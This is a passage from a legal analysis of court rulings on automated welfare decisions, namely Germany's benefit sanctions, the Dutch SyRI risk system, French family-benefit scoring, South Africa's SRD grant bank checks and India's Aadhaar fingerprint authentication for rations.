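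The judgment more clearly rules out cutting people's benefits because a trained model rates them as unlikely to cooperate, based on their resemblance to earlier claimants who had not. The court held that people must be able to end a cut "by way of their own behaviour". A woman rated this way because of her age and past employment could do nothing to change her rating, so a cut based on it would fail this requirement even if the model were accurate on average. No German court has had to rule on such a system.

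### A missed appointment

Suppose a program applies a fixed rule that cuts benefits by 30% for three months when someone misses a job centre appointment without a medical certificate for that day. A woman who receives 500 euros a month misses her Monday appointment because she is in bed with a high fever. She sees a doctor on Thursday, but the doctor will only certify that she is ill from then on. The program applies the rule correctly and cuts her benefit by 150 euros a month, or 450 euros in all.

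Under a more flexible law, the office would first ask whether she had a good reason to stay away. That question is separate from hardship, since German law already excused people with a good reason before 2019. Thursday's certificate makes her account of Monday quite believable, and an official who accepts it would not cut her benefits.

Suppose the official doesn't believe her. Under a hardship clause, the office must still ask how losing 150 euros would affect her. Perhaps she is two months behind on her electricity bill, the supplier is about to disconnect her, and she keeps insulin in the fridge. These facts are unrelated to the appointment, so a program that only collects excuses for absence would not record them. The office can drop the cut even if it thinks she broke the rule.

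If there is no hardship, she can still reduce her loss by attending a new appointment. If she does so two weeks after the cut begins, the court's temporary rules allow the cut to last at most another month, so she loses no more than 225 euros instead of 450.

The example applies the court's reasoning to missed appointments, which the court did not rule on. At the time, a missed appointment led to a 10% cut under a separate provision. Parliament has rewritten the sanctions several times since.

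### How SyRI picked people to investigate

According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Dutch government used the System Risk Indication (SyRI) to detect fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI did not cut anyone's benefit. Municipalities and national agencies could ask for a SyRI project in a particular area, and they chose poor neighbourhoods. The law let them combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, benefits and education.

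A separate bureau replaced the names with codes, merged the files and ran them through a risk model. For instance, if a woman claimed a benefit as a single person while other records suggested that a partner lived at her address, the model might flag her case. The bureau restored the names in the flagged cases and passed them to analysts at the social affairs ministry, who decided which ones to report to the agencies as worth investigating. The ministry did not tell people that it had issued a risk report about them. The agencies could then investigate, and an official would decide whether there had been fraud.

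SyRI was thus a decision-support system, with some human review before any investigation. But nobody outside the government could examine the model. The government refused to disclose the indicators or their weights because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

### What the Hague court decided and what it left open

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over the SyRI legislation. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, supported them with a brief warning of threats to human rights "in particular for the poorest in society", according to the ASIL comment on the judgment. Dutch courts may not review acts of parliament against the national constitution, so the judges applied international law that binds everyone in the Netherlands. They tested the legislation against Article 8 of the European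 Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI law violated Article 8. It accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate and important aim, and that the state may use new technology to pursue it. But it said that a state which does so has a special responsibility to strike a fair balance with privacy. The law failed because it was not transparent enough and did not let anyone verify how the system worked. ESCR-Net's summary of the case presents the result as a finding that the government's interests were too weak, which is slightly misleading because the same interests might have justified a system with better safeguards.

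Secrecy also kept the court from establishing how SyRI worked and whether it discriminated. The state said that SyRI only compared data using fairly simple rules, while the claimants suspected that it profiled people with a model that could learn. The court could not tell who was right, and noted that the law allowed more advanced methods. The court also saw a risk that SyRI discriminated against people with low incomes or a migrant background, because the agencies used it only in deprived areas, but it could not check whether this had happened.

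The judges expressly left open whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR and, if so, whether an exception applied. They did not need to decide this, because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people against serious intrusions whether or not there is a "decision". It was enough that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even though it did not change anyone's legal position.

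OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* predicted that the ruling would have influence well beyond the Netherlands. The ruling has become a standard reference for campaigners, but it is a trial court's judgment on one statute. The government did not appeal, so no higher court confirmed the reasoning. A government that published its model, told people about their risk reports and collected less data would have a good chance of satisfying Article 8. If it then stopped someone's benefit because of a false flag, a right to a subsistence minimum would help that person more than the Hague ruling would.

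### The challenge to the French family benefit score

The most important pending case on welfare scoring is in France, where the national family benefits fund, Cnaf, uses a model to help choose whose file to check. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the fund processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores every month. People get higher scores if they have a low income, are unemployed or receive the minimum income or disability benefits. The scores run from 0 to 1 (La Quadrature du Net, *Application instituting proceedings*, 2024).

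La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organisations brought the case before the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more joined in January 2026. They rely on data protection and the ban on discrimination, and they want the court to prohibit the scoring or refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling has been reported since.

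Unlike the Dutch government, which tried to keep everything secret, Cnaf published the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026. But the decision that the claimants are challenging concerned an older model, which Cnaf used until that month, and La Quadrature du Net (2026) had to request that model's code separately. The court could therefore rule on a model that Cnaf no longer uses.

The claimants also invoke Article 22. Cnaf (2026) describes the new model as a decision aid for its inspectors, who also pick files because of inconsistencies in the records. But participants at a November 2025 meeting of Cnaf's own ethics group saw a real risk that courts would treat the score as an automated decision if it largely determined what happened next, even with a person involved. The SCHUFA judgment used the same reasoning. The claimants still have to show that being selected for a check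 affects someone about as seriously as a legal decision would. The Hague court's finding that a risk report significantly affects private life would help them, though it does not bind French judges. Their argument would be considerably stronger if the fund stopped payments during a check.

The group also discussed whether to choose people at random. Suppose that inspectors find a serious error in 30 of every 1,000 files picked at random and in 150 of every 1,000 picked by score. Random checks would then find far fewer errors. But if disabled people on low incomes are four times as likely as others to have a high score, inspectors who use scores will also check the honest ones far more often than their neighbours. The fund has to justify this difference. In *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, criticised the justifications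 for such targeting as approximate and the evaluation of its effects as inadequate.

Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports that the French employment agency, France Travail, has also tested a model on 7,000 files to choose which jobseekers to check first, and might extend it to more than six million people. The model does not impose sanctions, but the jobseekers it selects are more likely to face one.

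Ending the scoring would not necessarily make the checks fairer. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) brought a separate case over checks that family benefit offices carry out at the request of the police. It says the police request several thousand of these checks a year, need not give reasons, and have used them against protesters arrested at a demonstration. A person chose each of those people, and choosing at random would have been fairer to them.

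## South Africa's automated checks on a poverty grant

In South Africa, software refuses welfare payments and can refuse the same person every month, whereas the Dutch and French programs picked out people for officials to investigate. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to adults under 60 who have less than R624 a month to live on. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Twala of the High Court in Pretoria struck down the rules behind the automated checks for this grant. In one sentence, he described the monthly bank check as fully automated and unconstitutional. That comes closer than the German or Dutch rulings to a ban on refusing welfare by machine.

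### From the online form to the bank check

The government introduced the grant in May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, and has extended it ever since. South Africa has no permanent grant for able-bodied, working-age adults with no income.

Under regulations issued in April 2022, a woman who wants the grant must apply on a phone or computer. Among other things, she must state how she usually gets basic necessities without the grant and how much money she received last month, including gifts.

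The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then looks for her in government records, including those of taxpayers, state-funded students and people drawing unemployment insurance. *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* (May, 2026) reports that the tax records could be 18 months out of date. Brenton van Vrede, a SASSA manager, admitted to May that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

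SASSA brought in the banks to get around this problem. Every month it sends them a file of names. Each bank adds up the money that came into each listed person's account during the previous month and reports whether the total was above R624. If the bank's result conflicts with government records, it overrides them.

Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant from March 2021 until January 2023, when SASSA told her that the bank check had found additional income. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

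Anyone SASSA refuses has 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal appointed by the minister. But the regulations barred people from submitting evidence they had not given SASSA when they applied. Under that rule, Sibya could not have sent the undertaker's bill to explain the deposit.

This decision is solely automated, and the software makes it using a fixed rule, not a trained model. Van Vrede told May that technicians checked the program for mistakes when people complained, and that it had never made one. He may well be right, since adding up deposits is easy and the R1,000 did arrive, but nobody asked whether a contribution to a funeral is income.

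### How many people the checks shut out

After the April 2022 regulations, applications fell within a month from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. In The Conversation's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the drop in successful applicants to the new digital process, but the same regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. SASSA approved about 69% of applications in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied. That decline reflects the online-only form and the lower limit more than the accuracy of the checks.

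The limit rose to R624 in August 2022, after the civil society group Black Sash sued the government and the two sides settled. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million, or 59%.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many refusals were wrong. A 2021 report by SALDRU, a South African research unit, suggested that 35% of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million, were falsely rejected because of out-of-date employment records. That estimate predates the current rules. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026) compares official reasons for about 300 refusals a month, from December 2023 to February 2024, with survey answers. SASSA had cited another source of income in 71% of the refusals, but according to the survey answers, only 24.1% had enough money to disqualify them. The Institute is one of the two organisations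 that brought the case, and people may understate their income in a survey, but they would have to understate it a lot to explain such a wide gap.

The low success rate of appeals is weaker evidence of the checks' accuracy than it seems. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023), fewer than 1% of appeals succeeded in each month from July to October 2022. None succeeded where SASSA had found too much income, although people lodged at least 1.2 million such appeals every month. A tribunal that finds no mistakes in several million cases cannot be examining them closely, even though most appeals would also fail if the checks were excellent. Without new evidence, the tribunal had little to examine.

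### What the judge held about each step

Although Twala ruled against the state overall, he agreed with its argument that a government spending public money on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, waste and payments to the wrong people, and that the risk of abuse is huge. He also upheld the questions on the form, which the applicants had attacked as irrelevant.

| Step | Finding | Main reason |
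|---|---|---|
| Applying online only | Unconstitutional; people must also be able to apply at SASSA offices | Many poor people have no smartphone or internet, and applicants for other grants can apply in person |
| Questions about money and necessities | Lawful | The answers help to show whether someone has an income |
| Counting every deposit as income | Wrong in law | Income means regular money from work, business or investments |
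| Government records | Unconstitutional | Both sides accepted that the records are unreliable |
| Monthly bank check | Unconstitutional | It ignores what a deposit was for |
| Appeals without new evidence | Unconstitutional | The state conceded that the appeal was too narrow |

The state argued that people should update their own entries in government databases. The judge called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government. He was equally unconvinced by the suggestion that villagers without a smartphone could borrow one from their chief.

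He also found that the state used the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. This finding is the part of his reasoning most open to challenge. The National Treasury denied any such purpose, and a rule that saves money may have some other aim. The judge relied heavily on the state's own warning that a narrower definition of income could cost up to R60 billion a year. That warning shows that the government knew how much its definition saved, but it is weaker evidence of why the government adopted it.

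The order goes further than the judge's reasons require. Twala's main objection to the bank check was that it treated gifts, one-off payments and other people's money as income, and he corrected that separately by defining income. Most of his criticism would not apply to a bank check that counted only wages and other regular payments. Yet the order declares the provisions for both bank checks and database checks invalid. As the regulations are worded, that would leave SASSA with only the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire, although the judge had just accepted that it needs safeguards. The applicants had proposed a milder alternative, in which SASSA would report to the court on how it was repairing the bank check and ignore the results until it had done so. May writes that the court ordered the government to improve the check, which is closer to that alternative than to the actual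 order.

### The words "fully automated"

In paragraph 130, which ends the passage on the bank check, the judge says he cannot fathom why the state would defend an "irrational and arbitrary" procedure that excludes people who are entitled to the grant. He infers that the state persists with it to cut the number of recipients. He then writes that the process, "which is fully automated, is unfair and unreasonable", and that it violates the constitution's guarantee of equality (section 9) and right to social security (section 27).

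The judge's words about automation read as a description of the check, though a lawyer could argue that they give a reason, so that the check is unfair because no human takes part in it. The words stand between commas, and he never explains why automation would make a check unfair. The preceding paragraphs criticise the crudeness of the rule, which ignores the purpose of a deposit and overlooks people who have no bank account or share one with their family. He agreed with those who called the check "a blunt instrument and inhumane", a description he traced to SASSA's own reports.

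Commentators who welcomed the ruling have mostly not claimed more. Gaffley is a director of the Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the appeal to warn about algorithms, but he writes that automated decisions are "not inherently unlawful". *Where social and economic justice meet* (Winchester, 2025) picks out three holdings for their far-reaching impact, none of them about automation: that the grant is permanent, that its value was too low, and that the state must budget for everyone who qualifies.

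### Whether clerks would have failed too

If SASSA had replaced the program with clerks who added up the deposits on printed bank statements and refused anyone whose total was above R624, the clerks would have refused Sibya as well. The finding under section 27 would stand, because the rule would still deny the grant to people who cannot support themselves.

The equality finding would probably also stand if a person did the calculation instead of a computer. Twala did not explain how section 9 applied to the bank check, but elsewhere he objected that the state treated these applicants worse than people who apply for other grants. The applicants had made the same complaint about the bank check, which other grants generally did not use.

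Part of the judgment is even an argument against human discretion. The regulations gave the bank check priority over the government records but set out no other method for resolving conflicts between them. The judge disapproved of leaving this to officials, because it gave them "unfettered discretion" where constitutional rights were at stake, and he wanted a better rule.

The decision would have passed if a clerk had been free to ask Sibya about the R1,000 and to disregard it after hearing about the funeral, and Sibya would have kept her grant. The decision needed individual assessment, and SASSA could have provided some of it without having a clerk review every case, for instance by letting people label each deposit and sending doubtful labels to an official.

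Automation still made the harm worse in practice. No agency would pay people to read millions of bank statements every month, so without software the checks would have been less frequent, perhaps twice a year. A woman who earns R900 in March and nothing in April or May averages R300 a month, well under the limit, but she loses one of the three payments under a monthly check. The software also left nobody in the process who might have noticed that a rule meant to detect wages was picking up funeral money.

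### What dignity added and what it could add

The judgment's opening summary lists the right to dignity, but the judge never cites section 10, which contains that right. He does quote other provisions that name dignity as a value of the constitution. The applicants had not asked the court to rely much more on dignity. Their lawyers, in SERI's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*, say the exclusions conflict with the right to social assistance in section 27. This fits the Constitutional Court's observation in *Dawood* that such cases are usually decided on a more specific right.

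Twala relied on dignity to help people whom the software had accepted but who had not been paid, a problem that had little to do with the checks. Between 10% and 15% of the people whom SASSA approved did not get their money in a given month. Twala quoted an earlier High Court judgment, *Ngalo*, under which treating people with dignity requires the state to act reasonably towards those who claim social grants. He then ordered the government to produce a plan "to address the human indignity" of waiting for money it had already granted.

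South African courts have used dignity more forcefully in other cases. In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), the Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty for murder. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, quoted the German judgment on life imprisonment and wrote that execution strips a prisoner of all dignity and treats him as an object for the state to eliminate. He used this idea, which resembles the object formula, to interpret the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment, and then asked whether the state could justify the penalty. It could not, because it had no proof that executions deterred murder much better than long imprisonment. A German court that found a violation of Article 1(1) would not have asked whether the state could justify it.

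*Makwanyane* therefore gives little support to the claim that people have a right to a human decision however accurate the machine is. If a South African court held that an automated refusal violated section 10, the state could still defend the refusal under section 36 as a reasonable limit, and accuracy and cost would be part of its defence. The case also gives a reason to be wary of human decisions, because Chaskalson observed that poverty, race and chance affected who was sentenced to death, in a system where people made every decision.

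*Khosa* (2004) is much more useful to a grant applicant. Parliament had reserved certain grants for citizens, which excluded Mozambicans who had settled in South Africa as permanent residents. The Constitutional Court held that this was unreasonable under section 27 and unfairly discriminatory. In the majority judgment, Yvonne Mokgoro wrote that people who cannot support themselves and get no grant become supplicants who must turn to others for the necessities of life, which seriously affects their dignity. The state objected to the cost in this case too, but the court replied that including permanent residents would add less than 2% to spending on grants, even on the higher estimate.

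Twala quoted *Khosa* on equality, basic needs and cost but not on supplicants, although that passage fits the bank check well because the check makes people worse off for having begged. If a man with no income asks his sister for R700 to buy food and she sends it to his account, SASSA refuses him the grant the next month because he has means. The applicants' barrister, Jason Brickhill, told the appeal court that this gives people a perverse incentive to starve in order to qualify (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). A court could reasonably call that a violation of dignity, but it would be one whether a bank's computer or a clerk found the R700.

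Relying on dignity could also change the result in future cases. The Institute for Economic Justice's *UBIC Briefing Note SASSA conditions* (2025) reports that the Treasury wants SASSA to extend the bank and database checks to older grants, including those for pensioners, disabled people and children. SASSA's contracts with six banks already provide for checks on these grants every six months. As SASSA checks more grants, it becomes harder to argue that it singles out one group, which weakens the equality argument but not the dignity argument. The right to dignity in section 10 also lacks the phrase "within its available resources", which limits the state's duty under section 27. The state would therefore have to justify the refusal instead of pointing to its budget from the outset.

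Besides sums and thresholds, the Treasury's conditions include biometric identity checks, which India has used to control access to food rations, and software that predicts which recipients are likely to commit fraud. A model trained to predict fraud would raise problems that the 2025 judgment did not have to consider, because the model's predictions can be harder to explain than a finding that a R1,000 deposit exceeds the R624 threshold.

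### The statute on automated decisions that nobody used

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 prohibits subjecting people to decisions with legal consequences or substantial effects if those decisions rest solely on automated processing meant to profile them. Its examples include profiles of creditworthiness, reliability, health and conduct. The rule resembles Article 15 of the EU's 1995 directive.

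Twala did not mention the act, although a grant refused by a fully automated check seems an obvious case for applying it. One of SASSA's two defences would be that a total of last month's deposits is not a profile, just as a tax calculation arguably is not. But the total is used to classify someone as able or unable to support herself, which is quite close to judging her creditworthiness. A court could accept or reject this defence.

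The other defence is an exception for decisions governed by a law that specifies appropriate measures to protect people's legitimate interests. The grant regulations are law, and they provide an appeal. But that appeal is hard to call appropriate if Sibya is not allowed to use it to explain the deposit. When a company relies on the separate exception for contracts, the act requires it to let people make representations and to give them enough information about the decision's underlying logic to do so. A judge would probably look to that standard when assessing the grant appeal, though the act does not expressly apply it to decisions governed by a law.

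The Legal Quorum, a website, describes the word "solely" in section 71 as an obvious loophole, since an agency could avoid the section by adding a trivial human review. South African courts have not issued a judgment like SCHUFA that would close it. SASSA has not needed the loophole so far, because nobody has made it justify its checks under section 71.

### The state's case on cost and scale

On 18 March 2025 Twala gave the government leave to appeal against the whole of his judgment. The appeal suspended his orders, so the checks continued. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026.

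The government's lawyers argued that only an automated process could work at this scale. Herman van Eeden, for the social development department and SASSA, said there were about 15 million people on the system and that requiring human intervention would lead to "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, said that no system is perfect and that "some compromises have to be made".

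The staffing argument is strong against having officials examine every application every month, but weaker against having them review refusals that people dispute. Brickhill put appeals at about a million a month, 99% of which SASSA's tribunal refuses. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 2,100 full-time staff. That is a lot of people for a poor state to hire, but it would not paralyze the program, and fewer people would appeal if the program stopped counting gifts as income.

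According to GroundUp, Marcus also told the court that the relief the applicants wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. Roberts gives the upper figure as R109 billion. Even the lowest figure is more than a third of the total budget for social grants, which is about R250 billion. Most of the cost is unrelated to automation, because the estimate depends on how far the government would have to raise the grant and the income limit.

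The earlier figure of R60 billion is more relevant because it concerns what counts as income. Twala's judgment calls it an increase in one place and the new total in another. At R370 a month, R60 billion would pay about 13.5 million people for a year. Adding them to the 8 million or so who already receive the grant would exceed the 18.3 million whom the government itself thinks are eligible, so the figure makes more sense as a total. On that reading, the government's estimate implies that a fairer definition of income would bring in around five million more people. Brickhill answered that a government short of money should openly tighten the criteria, and that affordability can never justify "arbitrary exclusions".

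The state is right in principle to cite fraud prevention, but the bank check is poorly suited to catching some of the fraud that has occurred. GroundUp's *How the SRD grant system has been defrauded* describes how fraudsters could once make dozens or even hundreds of applications a day, at one point using only a laptop, and says that many of these false claims probably still pass the monthly test. That is plausible, because an account opened only to collect a stolen grant can show no other income, while a real person's account shows any money her relatives send her.

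The judges seemed most troubled by the online-only rule. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at a SASSA office. The government pointed to self-help kiosks, which Brickhill said existed only at some offices. He added that SASSA could keep its online system and offer in-person applications as an extra option for a minority.

Only the friend of the court, the Global Center on AI Governance, focused on automation. Gaertner, in *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, sets out the Center's position that such technology can be harmful and discriminatory without the necessary safeguards. At the hearing its counsel, Letlhogonolo Mokgoroane, argued that an automated decision about "survival support" requires individual reasons that the person can understand, and that a bare online refusal falls below the constitutional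 minimum. Counsel also asked the court to ensure that people's rights to dignity, equality and just administrative action "are not lost to the machine". If the judges accepted this argument, South Africa would have a constitutional duty to explain automated refusals, but people would still have no right to a decision made by a person. The judges could also decide the whole appeal on the meaning of income, without ruling on the argument about automation.

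The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has meanwhile extended the grant to March 2028. It has also held back its plan for a permanent basic income because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the ruling.

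## India's biometric identity system and exclusion from food rations

Unlike South Africa's bank check, the fingerprint check in an Indian ration shop measures nothing about a claimant's finances. A family can be refused rice because a grandmother's fingerprints have worn away, even if nobody doubts that the family is poor. India's Supreme Court dealt with such refusals on 26 September 2018, in a case about Aadhaar, the national identity system. Its judges relied on dignity far more than Judge Twala did, but disagreed about what it required. Four of the five upheld the requirement to use Aadhaar for benefits. The lead opinion reasoned that the requirement served the dignity of the poor, while the fifth judge thought it violated their dignity.

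### How dignity entered Article 21

Article 21 allows the state to take away a person's life or liberty only by "procedure established by law". At first the Supreme Court accepted almost any procedure that a valid statute laid down. In 1977 the government impounded the passport of Maneka Gandhi, a journalist, and refused to give her reasons. In *Maneka Gandhi* (1978) the court held that the procedure must also be fair, just and reasonable, which normally means the person gets a hearing.

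In 1981, India's Supreme Court held that the right to life includes living with dignity, in a case about prison visits. The Delhi authorities were holding Francis Coralie Mullin, a British woman, without trial. She could see her small daughter only once a month, and her lawyer only with an official present. The court struck down these limits. It said that the right to life covers more than physical survival and includes necessities such as adequate food, clothing and shelter. The judges did not need the remark about food to decide the case, but later courts built on it.

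K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012. The government replied that the constitution contained no right to privacy, so nine judges first had to settle that point. In *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2017), the Supreme Court of India held unanimously that Article 21 protects privacy as part of liberty, dignity and autonomy. The state may limit privacy only through a law that has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The court left the validity of Aadhaar to a smaller bench, but accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in getting scarce welfare to the right people. It also rejected the claim that "the poor need no civil and political rights", so the government could not defend Aadhaar simply by arguing that hungry people don't need privacy.

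### From a fingerprint to a bag of rice

To enrol in Aadhaar, a resident gives her name, date of birth, gender and address to an enrolment agency, often a private company, which photographs her and scans her ten fingerprints and both irises. A central server compares these scans with everyone else's to check that she has not enrolled before, then issues a random 12-digit number. By 2018 more than 1.1 billion people had one. Enrolment is formally voluntary, but section 7 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 lets the government demand the number from anyone who wants a subsidy or benefit paid from central funds, so poor people have little choice.

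At the ration shop, the dealer enters the household's ration card number into a machine, and a member of the household puts a finger on the reader. A server compares the print with the stored one and returns yes or no. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so the software calculates how similar they are and accepts the match if the result is above a threshold. A lower threshold would turn away fewer genuine customers but let in more impostors. This is a solely automated decision about a person's identity, and it does not take into account whether that person is poor or what will happen if they go home without food.

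Jean Drèze, an economist who has studied the ration system for years, pointed out that five things must work at once: the Aadhaar number entered in the ration database, the shop's machine, the internet connection, the remote servers and the fingerprint software. If each worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work on only about 90% of attempts. A family can come back another day if the network was down, perhaps losing a day's wages, but that does not help a widow whose fingerprints the reader can never recognise.

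### How often the machine says no

The judges had several figures for how often biometric authentication failed, and the highest was about 200 times the lowest. The Supreme Court of India cited a 2012 study of fingerprint tests in rural areas, which had fairly encouraging results. Chandrachud, the dissenting judge, cited less encouraging figures from a parliamentary committee, the government's own Economic Survey and small field studies. According to Chinmaya IAS's *The benefits being projected in Aadhaar's name are not backed*, a reposted newspaper column, the authority that runs Aadhaar gave the court two quite different sets of numbers.

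| Failure figure | Where it came from | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.232% | The Aadhaar authority's claim of 99.76% "biometric accuracy" | About 2.76 million people, on the challengers' calculation |
| 6% for fingerprints, 8.54% for irises | The same authority, according to the column | Failed authentications |
| 3.5% with one finger, 0.7% with two | The 2012 study | Errors in a test, which also found that 1.87% of people could not use fingerprints at all |
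| Up to 15% | Parliamentary committee, 2011 | A forecast, based on how many Indians do manual labour |
| 49% in Jharkhand, 37% in Rajasthan, 6% in Gujarat | Economic Survey, 2016–17 | Authentication failures reported by states |

These figures measure different things. Matching software can be 99% accurate while authentication fails every afternoon at a village shop because rain has cut the connection. Someone who fails on Monday may also succeed on Tuesday and still get that month's food, so the Jharkhand figure does not mean that half the state's families on rations went hungry.

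Household studies measure more directly whether people get their rations. A survey of 80 households in Hyderabad found that 10% had lost rations because one of the five components failed. In Andhra Pradesh, 22% of beneficiaries did not collect their rations in May 2015. The state government commissioned a study of five shops, which found that half of the beneficiaries in the surveyed areas could not get their rations because of technical faults, poor training or mismatched numbers. Both samples are tiny, but they suggest that 0.232% is a poor guide to what happens in the shops.

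The government also had evidence of fraud. An audit report from 2000 counted 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states, and the Planning Commission estimated in 2005 that nearly 17% of the grain was lost through cards for people who did not exist. Fingerprint checks can stop that kind of fraud, but they do little about a dealer who hands over 18 kilos and records 20, because they confirm that the customer was in the shop but not how much grain the customer received. A survey in rural Jharkhand by Drèze and colleagues found that this second kind of fraud was the main form of corruption there, and that the machines had not reduced it.

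### Why the majority upheld the requirement

Justice A. K. Sikri wrote the main opinion for three judges in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018). He took the proportionality test from Barak and the German courts. Quoting an earlier Indian judgment, he wrote that "there are no absolute constitutional rights", or almost none. The court in that earlier case acknowledged that some experts make an exception for dignity, but Sikri still weighed dignity.

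Sikri described the case as a conflict between "two facets of dignity of the same individual". Privacy protects dignity because people should control information about their own bodies. But a person who cannot feed herself does not live in dignity either, and here Sikri quoted the German judgment of 2010 on the subsistence minimum. He considered the collection of a few scans and some basic facts a minimal intrusion. In his view, Aadhaar gave poor people dignity because it let the state deliver food, work and pensions that thieves had been taking from them.

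The challengers replied that even 0.232% meant millions of people without food. Sikri answered that if the court scrapped Aadhaar, the other 99.76% would suffer, and that a project helping hundreds of millions "cannot be crucified on the unproven plea of exclusion of some". He would "plug the loopholes rather than axe a project". The field studies did not persuade him because the government disputed them and no court had tested them. But he insisted that the state must not deny entitled people a benefit because age, injury or illness had changed their fingerprints. He recorded a promise from the Attorney General, the government's chief lawyer, that no deserving person would lose a benefit because authentication failed, and suggested that the regulations provide other ways to prove identity.

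Ashok Bhushan, who wrote separately but agreed on this issue, read section 7 in a similar way. He reasoned that it allows the government to require authentication but does not tell officials to withhold benefits when authentication fails. In his view, a few wrongful refusals in so large a programme did not make the section unconstitutional.

The argument about the 99.76% is the weakest part of the main opinion. The judges could have kept Aadhaar and allowed people to use another document whenever the reader failed, so they did not have to choose between Aadhaar and the old system with all its leaks. They did this for children, ordering that no child may lose a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number and that officials must accept other documents. If such documents are good enough for a child's school meal, it is hard to see why adults should have to rely on a promise to get their rice. Sikri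 also treated evidence unevenly, dismissing the studies of exclusion as untested while relying on the authority's accuracy claim and on official reports about fraud. In fairness, the challengers had based their own argument on the 0.232% figure.

The majority struck down the rule requiring people to link their bank accounts to Aadhaar because it limited privacy disproportionately. It also quashed a similar instruction for mobile phones because no law supported it, and stopped private companies from demanding Aadhaar under a contract. But poor people still had to identify themselves by fingerprint to get food rations.

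### Chandrachud's dissent

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud would have struck down the whole programme, partly because he thought the Aadhaar Act did not qualify as a money bill. Passing it as one had let the government bypass the upper house. In his opinion in *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) v. Union of India* (2018), he also held that the state violates a person's dignity when it refuses her a benefit because of a technical error that is "no fault of the individual".

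Chandrachud accepted that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but objected that the authority had known since 2009 that fingerprint matching might be unreliable at this scale and had gone ahead anyway. In December 2017 the central government told its departments to use iris scanners, one-time passwords or, if nothing else worked, a written register of people who had shown their Aadhaar card. Chandrachud thought officials should have planned for failed fingerprint matches before people lost their food. He wrote that rights cannot depend on "algorithms or probabilities", and that no failure rate in welfare is acceptable.

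That last standard makes more sense as a demand about who bears the risk of mistakes than as a literal rule, which would also exclude paper records because clerks lose files and misspell names. The state chose this system, and a labourer with worn fingers cannot fix it, so the state should feed her while it sorts out the mistake. Chandrachud did not hold that an official must make the decision. His reasoning would apply equally to a clerk who turned people away because their signatures had become shaky, and it would allow a fully automatic shop that released the grain whenever the fingerprint reader failed.

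The state introduced the machines partly because dealers were stealing grain. A dealer who may hand out rations without a fingerprint can enter false exceptions in the written register and sell the rice. He can also tell an honest customer that the exception does not exist. Human review in the shop therefore helps only if someone other than the dealer does it, such as a village official whom customers can reach the same day.

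Chandrachud's other objection was that Aadhaar reduces people to a number. ThePrint's *Why Justice D.Y. Chandrachud gave a dissenting judgment on Aadhaar* quotes his statement that "identity is necessarily a plural concept". A woman may be a farm worker, a mother and a member of a religious minority, and the constitution protects her in each role. In his view, Aadhaar merged these identities into 12 digits and took away her freedom to identify herself in another way. He quoted a German court's warning, in a 1983 judgment on the census, that automated processing must not turn people into mere objects of information.

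This objection is closer to the object formula than anything he said about food, but it is less convincing. Ration cards had numbers long before Aadhaar, and a woman doesn't stop being a mother because a database identifies her by number. The argument is stronger when it concerns linking records. If her bank, clinic and ration shop all record the same number, anyone with access to those records can combine them and reconstruct much of her life. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had warned against cataloguing people in this way in its 1969 microcensus decision.

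Chandrachud answered the majority's balancing of rights by saying that "one right cannot be taken away at the behest of the other", The Hindu reported. Lawyers told ThePrint that his dissent would be valuable if the court ever reconsidered the ruling. In January 2021 a majority refused to reopen the case, and Chandrachud dissented again.

### Dignity on both sides of the scale

Sikri's claim that he was balancing two interests of the same person is true of most users, who give up some privacy and get their rations. But a woman whose fingerprint never matches gives up the same privacy and gets no food. In her case the court was weighing one person's dignity against the welfare of the many others who do get rations, which is much harder to justify and which the opinion does not really discuss.

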